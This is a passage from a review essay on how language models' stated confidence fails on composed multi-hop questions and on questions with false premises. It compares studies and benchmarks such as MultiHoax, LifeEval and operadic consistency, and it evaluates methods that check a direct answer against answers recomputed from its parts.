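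The same rate undermines another of Lathkar's claims, that more capable models are more confidently wrong. On the main measure, the Claude models' scores do rise with capability, from 0.582 for Haiku to 0.702 for Sonnet and 0.731 for Opus 4.6. But on the plainer measure, 86% of Haiku's wrong answers sounded confident, compared with 48% for the more capable Sonnet.

This single-author preprint contains some inconsistent figures. It reports that the graph system answered 99 of the 160 questions (62%) better, but elsewhere gives that share as 44%. When Lathkar repeated the test with no supplied facts on 200 other MuSiQue questions, the measure was 0.531, which isn't distinguishable from chance. Lathkar attributes this to the very short reference answers in that set, which make the scoring less reliable.

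Only a more modest result holds up. Under the second wording-based score, supplying one fact raised Sonnet's average confidence by about 0.02 in both groups. A correct fact should make a model a little more confident, since it makes a right answer more likely. To show that the added fact made Sonnet overconfident, Lathkar would have to grade the new answers and compare their accuracy with the new confidence.

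The result could also depend on how confidence was measured. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures through the same short conversations and found that they often moved in different directions. When a user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell, although its accuracy stayed flat. The probability of its answer's tokens often rose, and a classifier trained on its internal states gave higher scores even to answers that stayed wrong. The probability the model assigned to "true" when asked about its own answer hardly changed.

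These differences affect calibration as well as confidence. After one extra message from the user, the expected calibration error went down for stated confidence and up for token probability, so the model's calibration improved by the first measure and worsened by the second. A score based on hedging words, such as Lathkar's, is another measure, and it can't replace the probability a model would state if asked.

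### Answering without the first document

Two other studies looked at how models behave when part of a chain is missing. Both help show how often a model answers without everything it needs, though neither measured stated confidence in remembered facts.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, gave models MuSiQue questions with up to 20 documents each, some relevant and some not. They then removed the document that answered the first hop. To check whether a model already knew the missing fact, they asked it the first-hop question separately, with no documents. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy before and after the removal.

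| First fact | How the model answered | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | Immediately | 26.0% → 20.8% | 28.6% → 29.1% | 29.7% → 28.8% |
| Not known | With chain of thought | 40.3% → 14.8% | 38.5% → 27.1% | 24.3% → 24.3% |
| Not known | After training on such questions | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.7% → 54.4% | 56.2% → 57.2% |
| Known | Immediately | 33.6% → 33.3% | 30.8% → 29.0% | 22.8% → 22.8% |
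| Known | With chain of thought | 40.2% → 30.0% | 30.8% → 39.7% | 20.7% → 23.9% |
| Known | After training on such questions | 57.5% → 52.2% | 40.7% → 41.6% | 54.3% → 54.3% |

On two-hop questions, removing the document usually hurt accuracy most when the model didn't already know the missing fact. In those cases, accuracy with chain of thought dropped from 40.3% to 14.8%. On four-hop questions, removing the document made almost no difference. The model still had the document containing the final answer, and the rest of the question may have been enough to identify that answer.

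The rows for unknown facts give a rough estimate of g, the rate of lucky hits. On two-hop questions it ranged from about 15% to 36%, depending on how the model answered. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a model working from memory, because the right answer was on the page and the model only had to choose it. They also show that training can raise accuracy partly by making a model better at finding answers without following the chain.

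Huang and colleagues conclude that models can't tell what they don't know, since they should refuse to answer when a link in the chain is missing. The test only partly supports this because it counted only right answers, so a refusal and a confident mistake both scored zero. The large drop with chain of thought could mean that Qwen gave many wrong answers, or that it declined because a link was missing. A right answer without the document shows that the model didn't refuse, but its confidence could have been very low.

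### Deciding when to stop searching

A system that searches in several rounds has to decide when it has found enough. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in 11 models. It used chemistry questions with one to four hops and left out those that the models could answer from memory. After each search for text, the system revised its provisional answer and then either searched again or stopped.

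The questions came with the correct chain of facts, so the researchers could check whether the system had found text about each hop. They report that systems sometimes stopped too early, and that missing evidence was a particular problem at the last hop. In the Curie question, this would be like looking up her birth year and then naming a president without looking up who was in office.

Stopping early is a kind of overconfidence in behaviour, since the system acts as though it has enough evidence when it doesn't. But stopping is only indirect evidence of confidence, because it also depends on the instructions and the number of searches allowed. The researchers also found that some newer models tended to skip the search loop. A model could therefore stop early because it was sure of its answer or because it followed the procedure badly.

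The researchers also found that searching in rounds did better than giving a model all the right passages at once, by up to 25.6 percentage points. The passages were not too long to read, since those for a four-hop question came to only about 750 tokens. Astaraki and colleagues report many failures to combine facts even when the evidence was complete. A system that checks only whether it has found every fact will therefore still overestimate its chance of being right, because it ignores the combining step, which accounts for 0.342 of the overconfidence in the example.

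### Harder questions produce more overconfidence anyway

Even if overconfidence did rise steadily with the number of hops, familiarity might not be a cause. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Composed questions are harder than the single facts they combine, so this effect alone would make models more overconfident on them.

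Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right on average. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

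Those question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which little else changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare it directly with the probability the model stated.

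| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Actual probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The easy and hard versions use equally familiar names and topics and differ only in the precision they require, but that difference is enough to turn underconfidence into strong overconfidence. Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when a task becomes harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does.

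In LifeEval, the models' confidence fell by 46.3 points while the actual probability fell by 82.4, or about 0.56 points of confidence for each point of probability. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 0.90 on single facts, and its confidence falls at the same rate on composed questions. If its accuracy drops to 0.513, its confidence will drop only to about 0.68, so it will be overconfident by 0.17 even if the names in the questions have no effect on its confidence. The rate for remembered facts could be quite different, since LifeEval is an unusual task. Still, researchers studying composed questions have to allow for this kind of effect before they attribute overconfidence to familiarity.

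Longer chains make the problem worse. If every hop is right 90% of the time and the model combines the facts perfectly, two hops succeed 81% of the time, three hops 73% and four hops 66%. A model that kept reporting 0.90 would go from 9 points of overconfidence at two hops to 24 at four. All of this overconfidence would come from not multiplying the probabilities of the hops, though a graph of it would look like evidence that chains of familiar facts mislead models.

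The size of the hard-easy effect varies widely between models. For each point that the best achievable score in LifeEval fell, overconfidence grew by an average of 0.73 points in the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 in the five reasoning models. It would grow by about one point in a model whose confidence did not change with difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 was close to this, at almost exactly 1, while DeepSeek-R1 was at 0.05.

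The better results for reasoning models suggest that the problem is not a fixed feature of language models. But difficulty is easy to detect in LifeEval because the prompt states the required precision, and a short question about Curie has no such cue. A model has to detect that the question needs two lookups and that it does badly at consecutive lookups. A good score on LifeEval doesn't show that it can do this.

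### How to separate familiarity from difficulty

A decisive experiment would vary how familiar the names are and whether the question requires combining facts, and keep everything else the same. In particular, the model would have to answer single-fact questions about familiar and unfamiliar people equally accurately. Otherwise, greater confidence about familiar people could simply reflect greater accuracy on the single facts.

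Comparing famous people with obscure ones born in the same year would be a reasonable start. The questions about Curie and an obscure contemporary would then share a bridge (1867) and an answer (Andrew Johnson). Invented people would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can't assign fame to real people at random, and famous people differ from obscure ones in many ways.

1. Invent several hundred people and train a model on short texts that state each person's year of birth.
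2. Choose half of them at random and add many more texts about them that never mention the year or anything that happened in it. This should make their names more familiar without teaching the model the fact it needs.
3. Ask for every year of birth in several wordings. Then pair each familiar person with an unfamiliar one who has the same year of birth and whose year the model recalls equally reliably.
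4. Ask about the year of birth and about the president in that year, in separate conversations. Record accuracy, stated confidence, token probability and the model's judgment of knowing before it answers.
5. Repeat the composed questions with a chain of thought, to see whether any effect of familiarity survives when the model writes down the year.

The second hop uses a real fact because models in the *Lessons* experiments failed to combine two invented facts. Because the people are invented, models cannot have memorised a shortcut from the name to the president.

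In a hypothetical example, the model gets 95% of the single questions and 50% of the composed ones right, whether or not the names are familiar. These results would mean different things.

| What affects confidence | Single, familiar | Single, unfamiliar | Composed, familiar | Composed, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Difficulty, plus familiarity on all questions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
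| Difficulty, plus familiarity on composed questions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

In the top row, the model is overconfident by 20 points on composed questions, but familiarity doesn't contribute to this. In the middle row, familiar names raise confidence by 10 points on all questions, so they add to the overconfidence on composed questions but have no larger effect there. Only the bottom row would show that familiarity makes the model especially overconfident when it has to combine facts.

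The extra texts could also make the model better at combining facts about the familiar people, which would justify some of its extra confidence. The researchers would therefore have to compare confidence with accuracy in each of the two groups. Ideally, they would also repeat the analysis on a subset where accuracy on composed questions is the same for both groups, because a difference in accuracy could bring back the hard-easy effect.

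With accuracy near 50%, the experiment would also need roughly 400 composed questions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in overconfidence. It would need even more to detect that familiarity matters more for composed questions than for single ones, so Lathkar's 160 questions would be too few.

Existing studies supply only parts of this design. Ni and colleagues asked only about single facts, Fu and colleagues did not change the names in their questions, and neither Lathkar nor Michael and colleagues varied familiarity. None of them varied familiarity and composition separately. Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiments came closest, but their participants were human.

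## Composed questions that have no answer

The United States has had a president in every year since 1789, so a model that gets Marie Curie's year of birth wrong can still name a president. In other questions, the second hop may have no answer. "Who won the men's football World Cup in the year Lionel Messi was born?" has none, because Messi was born in 1987 and the nearest tournaments were in 1986 and 1990. In function notation, f(x) is 1987, but g, which gives the winner in a particular year, is undefined at 1987.

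Researchers call a mistaken assumption, such as that there was a World Cup in 1987, a false premise or false presupposition. A model can detect many false premises with a single fact. If it has learned that Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize was in physics, it can reject a question about when he won the prize in chemistry. In the Messi question, the error appears only after the model has recovered the bridge, 1987. Messi and the World Cup are both real and familiar, so recognising them can't reveal the error. Experiments on single-name questions suggest that familiar names suppress refusal. If that also applies here, neither name would prompt the model to refuse.

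The question also has a plausible wrong answer, Argentina, which won in 1986 and again in 2022 with Messi as captain. A model could answer "Argentina" because it puts Messi's birth a year too early, treats 1987 as close enough to 1986, or associates him with Argentina and the World Cup.

### How MultiHoax tests false premises

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, built 700 composed questions that all contain a false premise.

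1. They used ChatGPT's search tool to find 15 Wikipedia pages for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects, such as food, sport and history.
2. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku extract 15 facts from each page and draft questions from them.
3. A reviewer chose ten questions for each country and subject, and rewrote those that needed only one hop or contained no falsehood.
4. Other reviewers compared every question with Wikipedia. They confirmed the falsehood in 576 questions, and the team corrected or clarified the other 124.

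One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's freestyle 125 kg gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, and no Iranian won that event. As in the Messi question, the error becomes apparent only once the intermediate fact, here the year of the Games, has been identified. Other questions are easier to reject, such as one about clubs that have won the FIFA World Cup, which only national teams can win.

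Each question came with three plausible answers and "I do not know", and only "I do not know" counted as correct. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. These are the results from February 2025.

| Model | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% |
| Gemini-2.0-pro-exp | 29% |
| GPT-4o-2024-11-20 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% |
| Deepseek-llm-7b-chat | 5% |

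GPT-4o's score on the 700 questions is indistinguishable from guessing. The three small models did worse than guessing, so they must have favoured the named answers over "I do not know". Claude did much better, but its lead is harder to interpret because another Claude model drafted the questions.

The kind of falsehood made little difference to the average score of the six models.

| What is false | Share of questions | Average accuracy |
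|---|---|---|
| The event never happened | 49% | 23.0% |
| The person or thing lacks the property | 36% | 22.0% |
| The fact does not hold in the stated scope | 13% | 20.5% |
| The entity cannot exist | 2% | 38.1% |

The Messi question belongs in the first row. The high figure in the last row comes from very few questions.

A hidden bridge did not seem to matter much either. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of questions of each type, was about 23% on both sequential and parallel questions. If the hidden bridge were the main obstacle, sequential questions should have been harder, unless the parallel ones were difficult for some other reason.

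When a model chose "I do not know", the researchers asked whether it was unsure or thought the question contained false information. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o gave the second reason 23% to 26% of the time. The paper doesn't state the denominator, but these are probably shares of the "I do not know" responses, because GPT-4o's figure is 25% and it chose "I do not know" on only 23% of the main task's questions. If so, Claude identified a false premise in only about 11% of all questions (0.46 × 0.23).

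There seem to be no published MultiHoax results for 2026 models. The closest figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of tests by Anthropic. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 57%. The summary doesn't describe the test questions as composed, so newer models may be much better at rejecting false premises in general and still miss those that depend on a bridge.

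### The Moses illusion

People overlook false premises too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they warned participants that some questions might be distorted, but participants still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson had participants mark statements true or false instead of answering questions.

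The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name is related to the right one. *The Moses illusion* notes that it disappears when "Nixon" replaces "Moses". *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists a Dutch study in which people missed 29% of closely related substitutions and 16% of more distant ones. The leading explanation is that people first compare the question roughly with what they know, and check the wording carefully only if something seems not to fit. Moses seems to fit because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God.

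Early language models made similar mistakes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that a version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 72% of such questions. The researchers also reset the model and asked it separately about the facts it had overlooked, such as where the Sagrada Família is.

The Moses question is only partly comparable to the Messi question. A careful reader can notice the wrong name in the Moses question, but every name in the Messi question is right, so finding the problem requires knowing the year Messi was born. A closer parallel would be a model that recovers 1987 and then treats it as a World Cup year because it is so close to 1986.

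### Overlooking a false premise or inventing a fact

A model that answers "Argentina" may have learned that there was no World Cup in 1987 but fail to use that fact, or it may lack the fact and make up an answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test that helps distinguish these cases. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness, but add no hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original confident mistake a semantic illusion, and they give the Moses question as an example. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the mistake a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty, they count the mistake as neither.

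Under this test, a model has had a semantic illusion if it first answers "Argentina" but says "there was no World Cup in 1987" when the question is reworded. The category includes any mistake that rewording can correct, so it is broader than overlooking a false premise.

The test can also mislabel composed questions. A model might know Messi's year of birth and every World Cup year, but fail to combine them in any wording. The test would classify this failure as a confabulation, which Kim and colleagues associate with missing or inaccessible knowledge, even though the model can state both facts. To detect the error, a researcher would have to ask about each hop separately. Rewording the question as "Messi was born in 1987. Who won the World Cup that year?" wouldn't be a fair test, because it supplies the bridge.

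The test may also count a lucky guess as knowledge. Among the mistakes the researchers labelled semantic illusions, a Gemma model typically answered only 17% of a question's 30 paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model 13%. On an ordinary question, a model that guessed correctly one time in ten would get at least one right answer in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

### Composition, acceptance or response format

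Shafiei and colleagues did not test the separate facts behind their questions, so their results can't show how many failures came from combining facts badly. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it tests the underlying facts with multiple-choice questions and includes answerable questions for comparison. Some of its unanswerable questions combine two real facts that have no answer in common, such as who edited the *Enneads* and also acted in *The Sixth Sense*. Others give an impossible date or offer only wrong candidates. These are the English results for some of the models.

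| Model | Knowledge tests passed | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 73% | 39% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 85% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 86% | 22% |

Llama 3 passed nearly as many knowledge tests as GPT-4 but refused fewer than half as many unanswerable questions, so missing facts can't explain most of the difference. When the researchers gave Llama 3 the facts and broke the question into steps, the gap between its two refusal rates grew from 21 to 75 points. Llama 3 therefore seems to have failed to combine the facts on its own, but the added text also included the rule that a question has no answer if the two sets of facts don't overlap, and this permission to object could have caused part of the improvement.

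Models also tend to accept the assumptions in a question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly questions presupposed false claims. Without reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B fell from 73% at the weakest level to 16% at the strongest. Reasoning helped but did not remove the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 75% to 37% without reasoning and from 80% to 55% with it. A model this sensitive to wording could answer the Messi question wrongly even if it had combined the facts correctly.

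The response format can also discourage objections. A model may work out that no Iranian won the 125 kg event, but MultiHoax has no option for saying so. The model might then choose Hassan Yazdani, who won gold at the same Games in a lighter class, as the nearest fit. When Shafiei and colleagues let four of the models write a short explanation with the answer, accuracy was still only 18% to 46%, but the sample reply in the prompt answered its question rather than objecting to it. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used a more suitable format, in which models could reply "don't know" if they lacked the answer and "wrong" if the question contained a mistake.

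Inviting a model to object can also lead it to reject true assumptions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge assumptions taken from questions about cancer. Without reasoning or reference texts, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. MultiHoax contains no sound questions, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score.

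Small changes to the Messi question could help to separate the explanations.

| Change to the question | Likely cause if the model now objects |
|---|---|
| Replace "the year Lionel Messi was born" with "1987" | It had failed to combine the facts |
| Ask whether there was a World Cup in the year Messi was born and, if so, who won | It had accepted the question's assumption |
| Add "No World Cup took place that year" to a list of possible answers | The format had discouraged an objection |

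The same changes should also be tried on a question that has an answer, such as who won the World Cup in the year Usain Bolt was born. Bolt was born in 1986, when Argentina won, so a model that objects to this question is rejecting questions indiscriminately.

### Confidence when there is no right answer

Any country that a model names in reply to the Messi question is wrong, so the model's confidence in that answer should be zero. But MultiHoax did not measure confidence, and a model can choose a wrong answer without being confident in it. For example, a model could give each of the three named options a probability of 0.27 and "I do not know" 0.19. It would then choose a name and fail.

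A test set in which every question has a false premise also exaggerates how overconfident a model would be in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found false premises in about 13%. Suppose a model never recognises false premises but answers 90% of sound questions correctly. On questions with that 13% share, it would be right 0.87 × 0.9 = 78% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.78 would be calibrated. If it kept that confidence on the test set, where every answer it named would be wrong, it would be overconfident by 78 percentage points.

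The more direct evidence on confidence comes from questions that aren't composed. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models on questions from Reddit, half of which had false premises. The table shows the AUROC of different signals for separating the questions with false premises from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |
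| Judgment of knowing before answering | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Classifiers that read internal states | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The models' token probabilities were therefore almost as high for questions that made no sense as for questions that did, although their internal states contained some sign of the problem. A model's judgment of whether it knows the answer is harder to interpret here, because a model that knows there was no World Cup in 1987 is right to say that it can answer the Messi question.

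Wagner also asked the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, about invented countries and real ones. Its token probabilities separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.49 on the Reddit questions. This fits the idea that unfamiliar names lower a model's confidence while a false premise about familiar things does not. But the short factual questions about countries differ in many other ways from the Reddit questions, which ask for long explanations, and neither set included a premise that becomes false only at the bridge.

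## Checking a composed answer against its parts

A model that answers the Curie question immediately may give a different answer when a user asks for each fact in turn. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and a user or a program can detect the error without knowing who was president.

1. Ask the model directly who was US president in the year Marie Curie was born. Suppose it answers Abraham Lincoln.
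2. Split the question into its hops: "In what year was Marie Curie born?" and "Who was US president in [year]?"
3. Ask the first hop in a new conversation. Suppose the model answers 1867.
4. Insert this bridge into the second hop, and ask in another new conversation who was US president in 1867. Suppose the model answers Andrew Johnson.
5. Compare the direct answer with the recomputed one. Lincoln and Johnson are different people, so the direct answer is suspect.

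This check requires no training, unlike popularity-based corrections and trained judgments of knowing. It has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the direct answer is right and whether it agrees with the answer built from the parts.

| Direct answer | Recomputed answer | Possible cause | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson (right) | Johnson | The model knows both facts and combines them | Accepts a right answer |
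| Lincoln (wrong) | Johnson | The model knows both facts but fails to combine them | Catches a mistake |
| Johnson (right) | Grant | The model gives 1876 when a user asks only for the year | Rejects a right answer |
| Grant (wrong) | Grant | The model has 1876 as the year on both routes | Misses a mistake |

The check works best when a model recalls both facts correctly and fails only to combine them. It can't detect an error about Curie's birth that affects both the composed answer and its parts.

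The check might also help with questions that have no answer, such as the one about Messi and the World Cup, but none of the studies below reports results for such questions.

### Declining to answer when the two answers differ

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the system abstain from answering when its direct and recomputed answers differ in meaning.

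The researchers obtained the recomputed answer in two ways. In the "assistive" condition, the prompt listed all the sub-questions, with blanks for the unknown answers, and the model worked through them in a single reply. In the "incremental" condition, the model answered each sub-question in a separate call, without seeing the original question or the other steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the sub-questions, and the researchers checked every set by hand.

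Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1, answered 1,433 questions from six collections, with no documents to consult. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each answer was right and whether two answers meant the same thing.

The published rates are enough to estimate how often each case occurred. These are approximate counts for two models in the assistive condition.

| Outcome | GPT-5.1, 282 MuSiQue questions | Llama 3.3 70B, 123 Bamboogle questions |
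|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 128 | 51 |
| Same answer, wrong | 55 | 8 |
| Different answers, only the direct one right | 24 | 5 |
| Different answers, only the recomputed one right | 25 | 38 |
| Different answers, both wrong | 50 | 21 |

For GPT-5.1, the rule would catch 75 of the 130 wrong direct answers and reject 24 right ones. The direct answer was right in about 70% of cases where the two answers agreed and 24% where they differed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but about 30% of the answers that pass would still be wrong. If GPT-5.1 stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer that passed, it would be overconfident by about 20 points.

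When GPT-5.1's two answers differed, the recomputed one was no more likely to be right than the direct one, and about half the time both were wrong. Madhwal and colleagues manually analyzed 100 examples across the six collections and attributed about 67% of failures to gaps in knowledge that made both answers wrong. In such cases, declining to answer makes more sense than switching to the recomputed answer. When Llama's two answers differed, however, the recomputed one was usually right, so a user of that model would do better to ask for the parts from the start.

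Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little accuracy from sub-questions because they have already learned to reason through the steps. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that it was allowed to reason, at a medium setting, before giving its "direct" answer. Llama had to answer in one line, so its low direct score includes failures to combine facts without writing out the steps, which writing them out can fix.

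One of their statistics makes agreement look more informative than it is. They divide the number of right answers when the two routes agree by the number when the routes differ. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Mintaka question collection, this ratio is about 50, which they interpret as a right answer being 50 times more likely when the routes agree. But the routes agreed on 93% of the questions, so most right answers would come from those questions even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy. Accuracy was about 90% when the routes agreed and 25% when they differed, so a right answer was less than four times as likely when they agreed.

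### Disagreement compared with asking "Are you sure?"

A check for mistakes that takes less compute is to ask the model whether it is sure of its answer and reject the answer if it replies no. The table compares this check with the disagreement rule in the assistive condition. For yes/no tests like these, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted.

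| Questions | GPT-5.1, "Are you sure?" | GPT-5.1, disagreement | Llama 3.3 70B, "Are you sure?" | Llama 3.3 70B, disagreement | Qwen3-8B, "Are you sure?" | Qwen3-8B, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Mintaka | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| CRAG | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
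| FRAMES | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Disagreement did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In all but one comparison, it also beat a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know". Most of the gain came from catching more mistakes. On Bamboogle, asking "Are you sure?" caught 37% of Llama's wrong answers, while disagreement caught 90%.

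The researchers emphasise another measure, F1, which combines the share of rejected answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the rule rejected. F1 is misleading when a model is nearly always wrong. Qwen3-8B got 88% of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so rejecting every answer would give an F1 of 0.94, higher than the disagreement rule's 0.91. Some of the published figures also conflict. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, the accuracy and agreement rates imply an F1 of about 0.55, but the reported value is 0.73, so the AUROC of 0.81 in the table may also be too high.

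GPT-5.1 did worse with the disagreement rule on CRAG because it often gave the same wrong answer by both routes. Asking the model whether it was sure caught some of these mistakes. Rejecting answers that failed either test raised AUROC to 0.81, so the two tests seem to catch partly different errors.

Madhwal and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, asking the direct question seven times and abstaining if no answer came up at least four times. On Bamboogle, this caught only 2% of Llama's errors. Much of this may be because Llama kept giving the same wrong answer, but the rule was also very lenient, since it accepted four matching answers even if the other three all differed. A stricter threshold would have caught more errors but also rejected more right answers.

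### Scoring the agreement

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, give the comparison a score from 0 to 1. The name comes from operad theory, the mathematics of systems that feed the output of one operation into another. In the notation used earlier, f gives a person's year of birth and g gives the president in a particular year. If m stands for the model's answer to a question, then:

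direct answer: a = m(g(f(x)))

bridge: b = m(f(x))

recomputed answer: c = m(g(b))

operadic consistency = s(a, c)

Here s measures how closely the two answers match. For names, s is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both names. "Andrew Johnson" and "President Andrew Johnson" score 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.8, while "Andrew Johnson" and "Abraham Lincoln" score 0. When the researchers need a yes/no verdict, they count 0.5 or more as agreement. By that rule, "Andrew Johnson" would agree with "Lyndon Johnson", a different president, because the two names score 0.5.

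The main experiment used 12 models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The two-step decompositions came with the questions or from a separate set of human annotations. The models were prompted not to explain their reasoning, so their direct answers depended on latent composition or shortcuts. They answered the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions from memory and were given the relevant passage for MuSiQue and DROP.

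Models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 across the 12 models on each set of questions. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show how well the score picks out individual mistakes. They may help estimate a new model's accuracy without an answer key, though the method still needs answer keys for the other models. When Bottman and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy from the other 11, they were off by 3.0 percentage points on average and 13.1 at worst.

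The next table shows how well different signals predicted whether individual direct answers were right. The measure, a pseudo-R², is 0 for a signal that doesn't help and 1 for a perfect one.

| Signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operadic consistency | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
| Agreement among ten chains of thought | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Agreement among ten immediate answers | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.152 |
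| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.191 | 0.152 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.044 |

Operadic consistency was the best single signal on two of the four sets, and it needs three model calls instead of ten. All the values are low, though, so none of these signals comes close to identifying every mistake. The last row shows a form of confidence read from output probabilities, and covers only nine of the models. This measure was almost useless for predicting which composed answers were right.

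These figures pool all the models, so the score may do well partly because it separates strong models from weak ones. Another analysis avoids this by ranking answers within each model. Adding operadic consistency to agreement among three chains of thought raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16.

That comparison still gives operadic consistency an unfair advantage. The signals were used to predict whether the immediate answer was right, but agreement among chains of thought is measured on the chains' own answers. Three chains can all reach Johnson when the immediate answer was Lincoln. A fairer test would compare the immediate answer with the answer from one chain of thought, which takes two calls and no decomposition, but the baselines don't include it.

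Bottman and colleagues also tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, on about 100 questions from each of four sets. Agreement among three samples predicted correctness better than operadic consistency did (pseudo-R² of 0.174 versus 0.128). Using both measures raised the pseudo-R² to 0.226, so each contains some information that the other lacks. The benefit of using both shrank when the researchers drew ten samples instead of three, and was indistinguishable from zero on two of the four sets.

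### Right answers that include wrong facts

A check on the final answer doesn't show whether a model reached Andrew Johnson through the year 1867 or 1866. *SAFE* (2026) cites earlier work by Ai Ishii and others in which a non-trivial share of right answers on standard sets of composed questions came from reasoning that the facts didn't fully support.

In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) address this by using a single prompt to get the model's answer, the facts behind it and a confidence score for each fact. The model writes each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A reply to the Curie question might look like this:

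| Part of the reply | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie, year of birth, 1866 | 0.50 |
| 1866, US president, Andrew Johnson | 0.95 |
| Answer: Andrew Johnson | 0.90 |

The president is correct, but the year is wrong. A reader can tell which fact to look up from the low score on the first triplet, but not from the high confidence in the answer or from a comparison of two final answers. This matters to a teacher or journalist who plans to reuse the year.

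Ishii and colleagues tested models from three families on composed questions in English and Japanese. Their best score for detecting right answers with faulty facts was 0.84 on their main measure of discrimination. Asking for all the scores together also improved the calibration of confidence in the final answer by up to 43%. Both figures are the best of several results, so a typical user should expect less.

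This method needs only one reply and no retraining, but the model scores its own facts while writing them. If it assigns high confidence to the wrong birth year for Curie, such as 1866, it will presumably give that triplet a high score too. The scores also don't cover the step that combines the facts.

### How the checks fail

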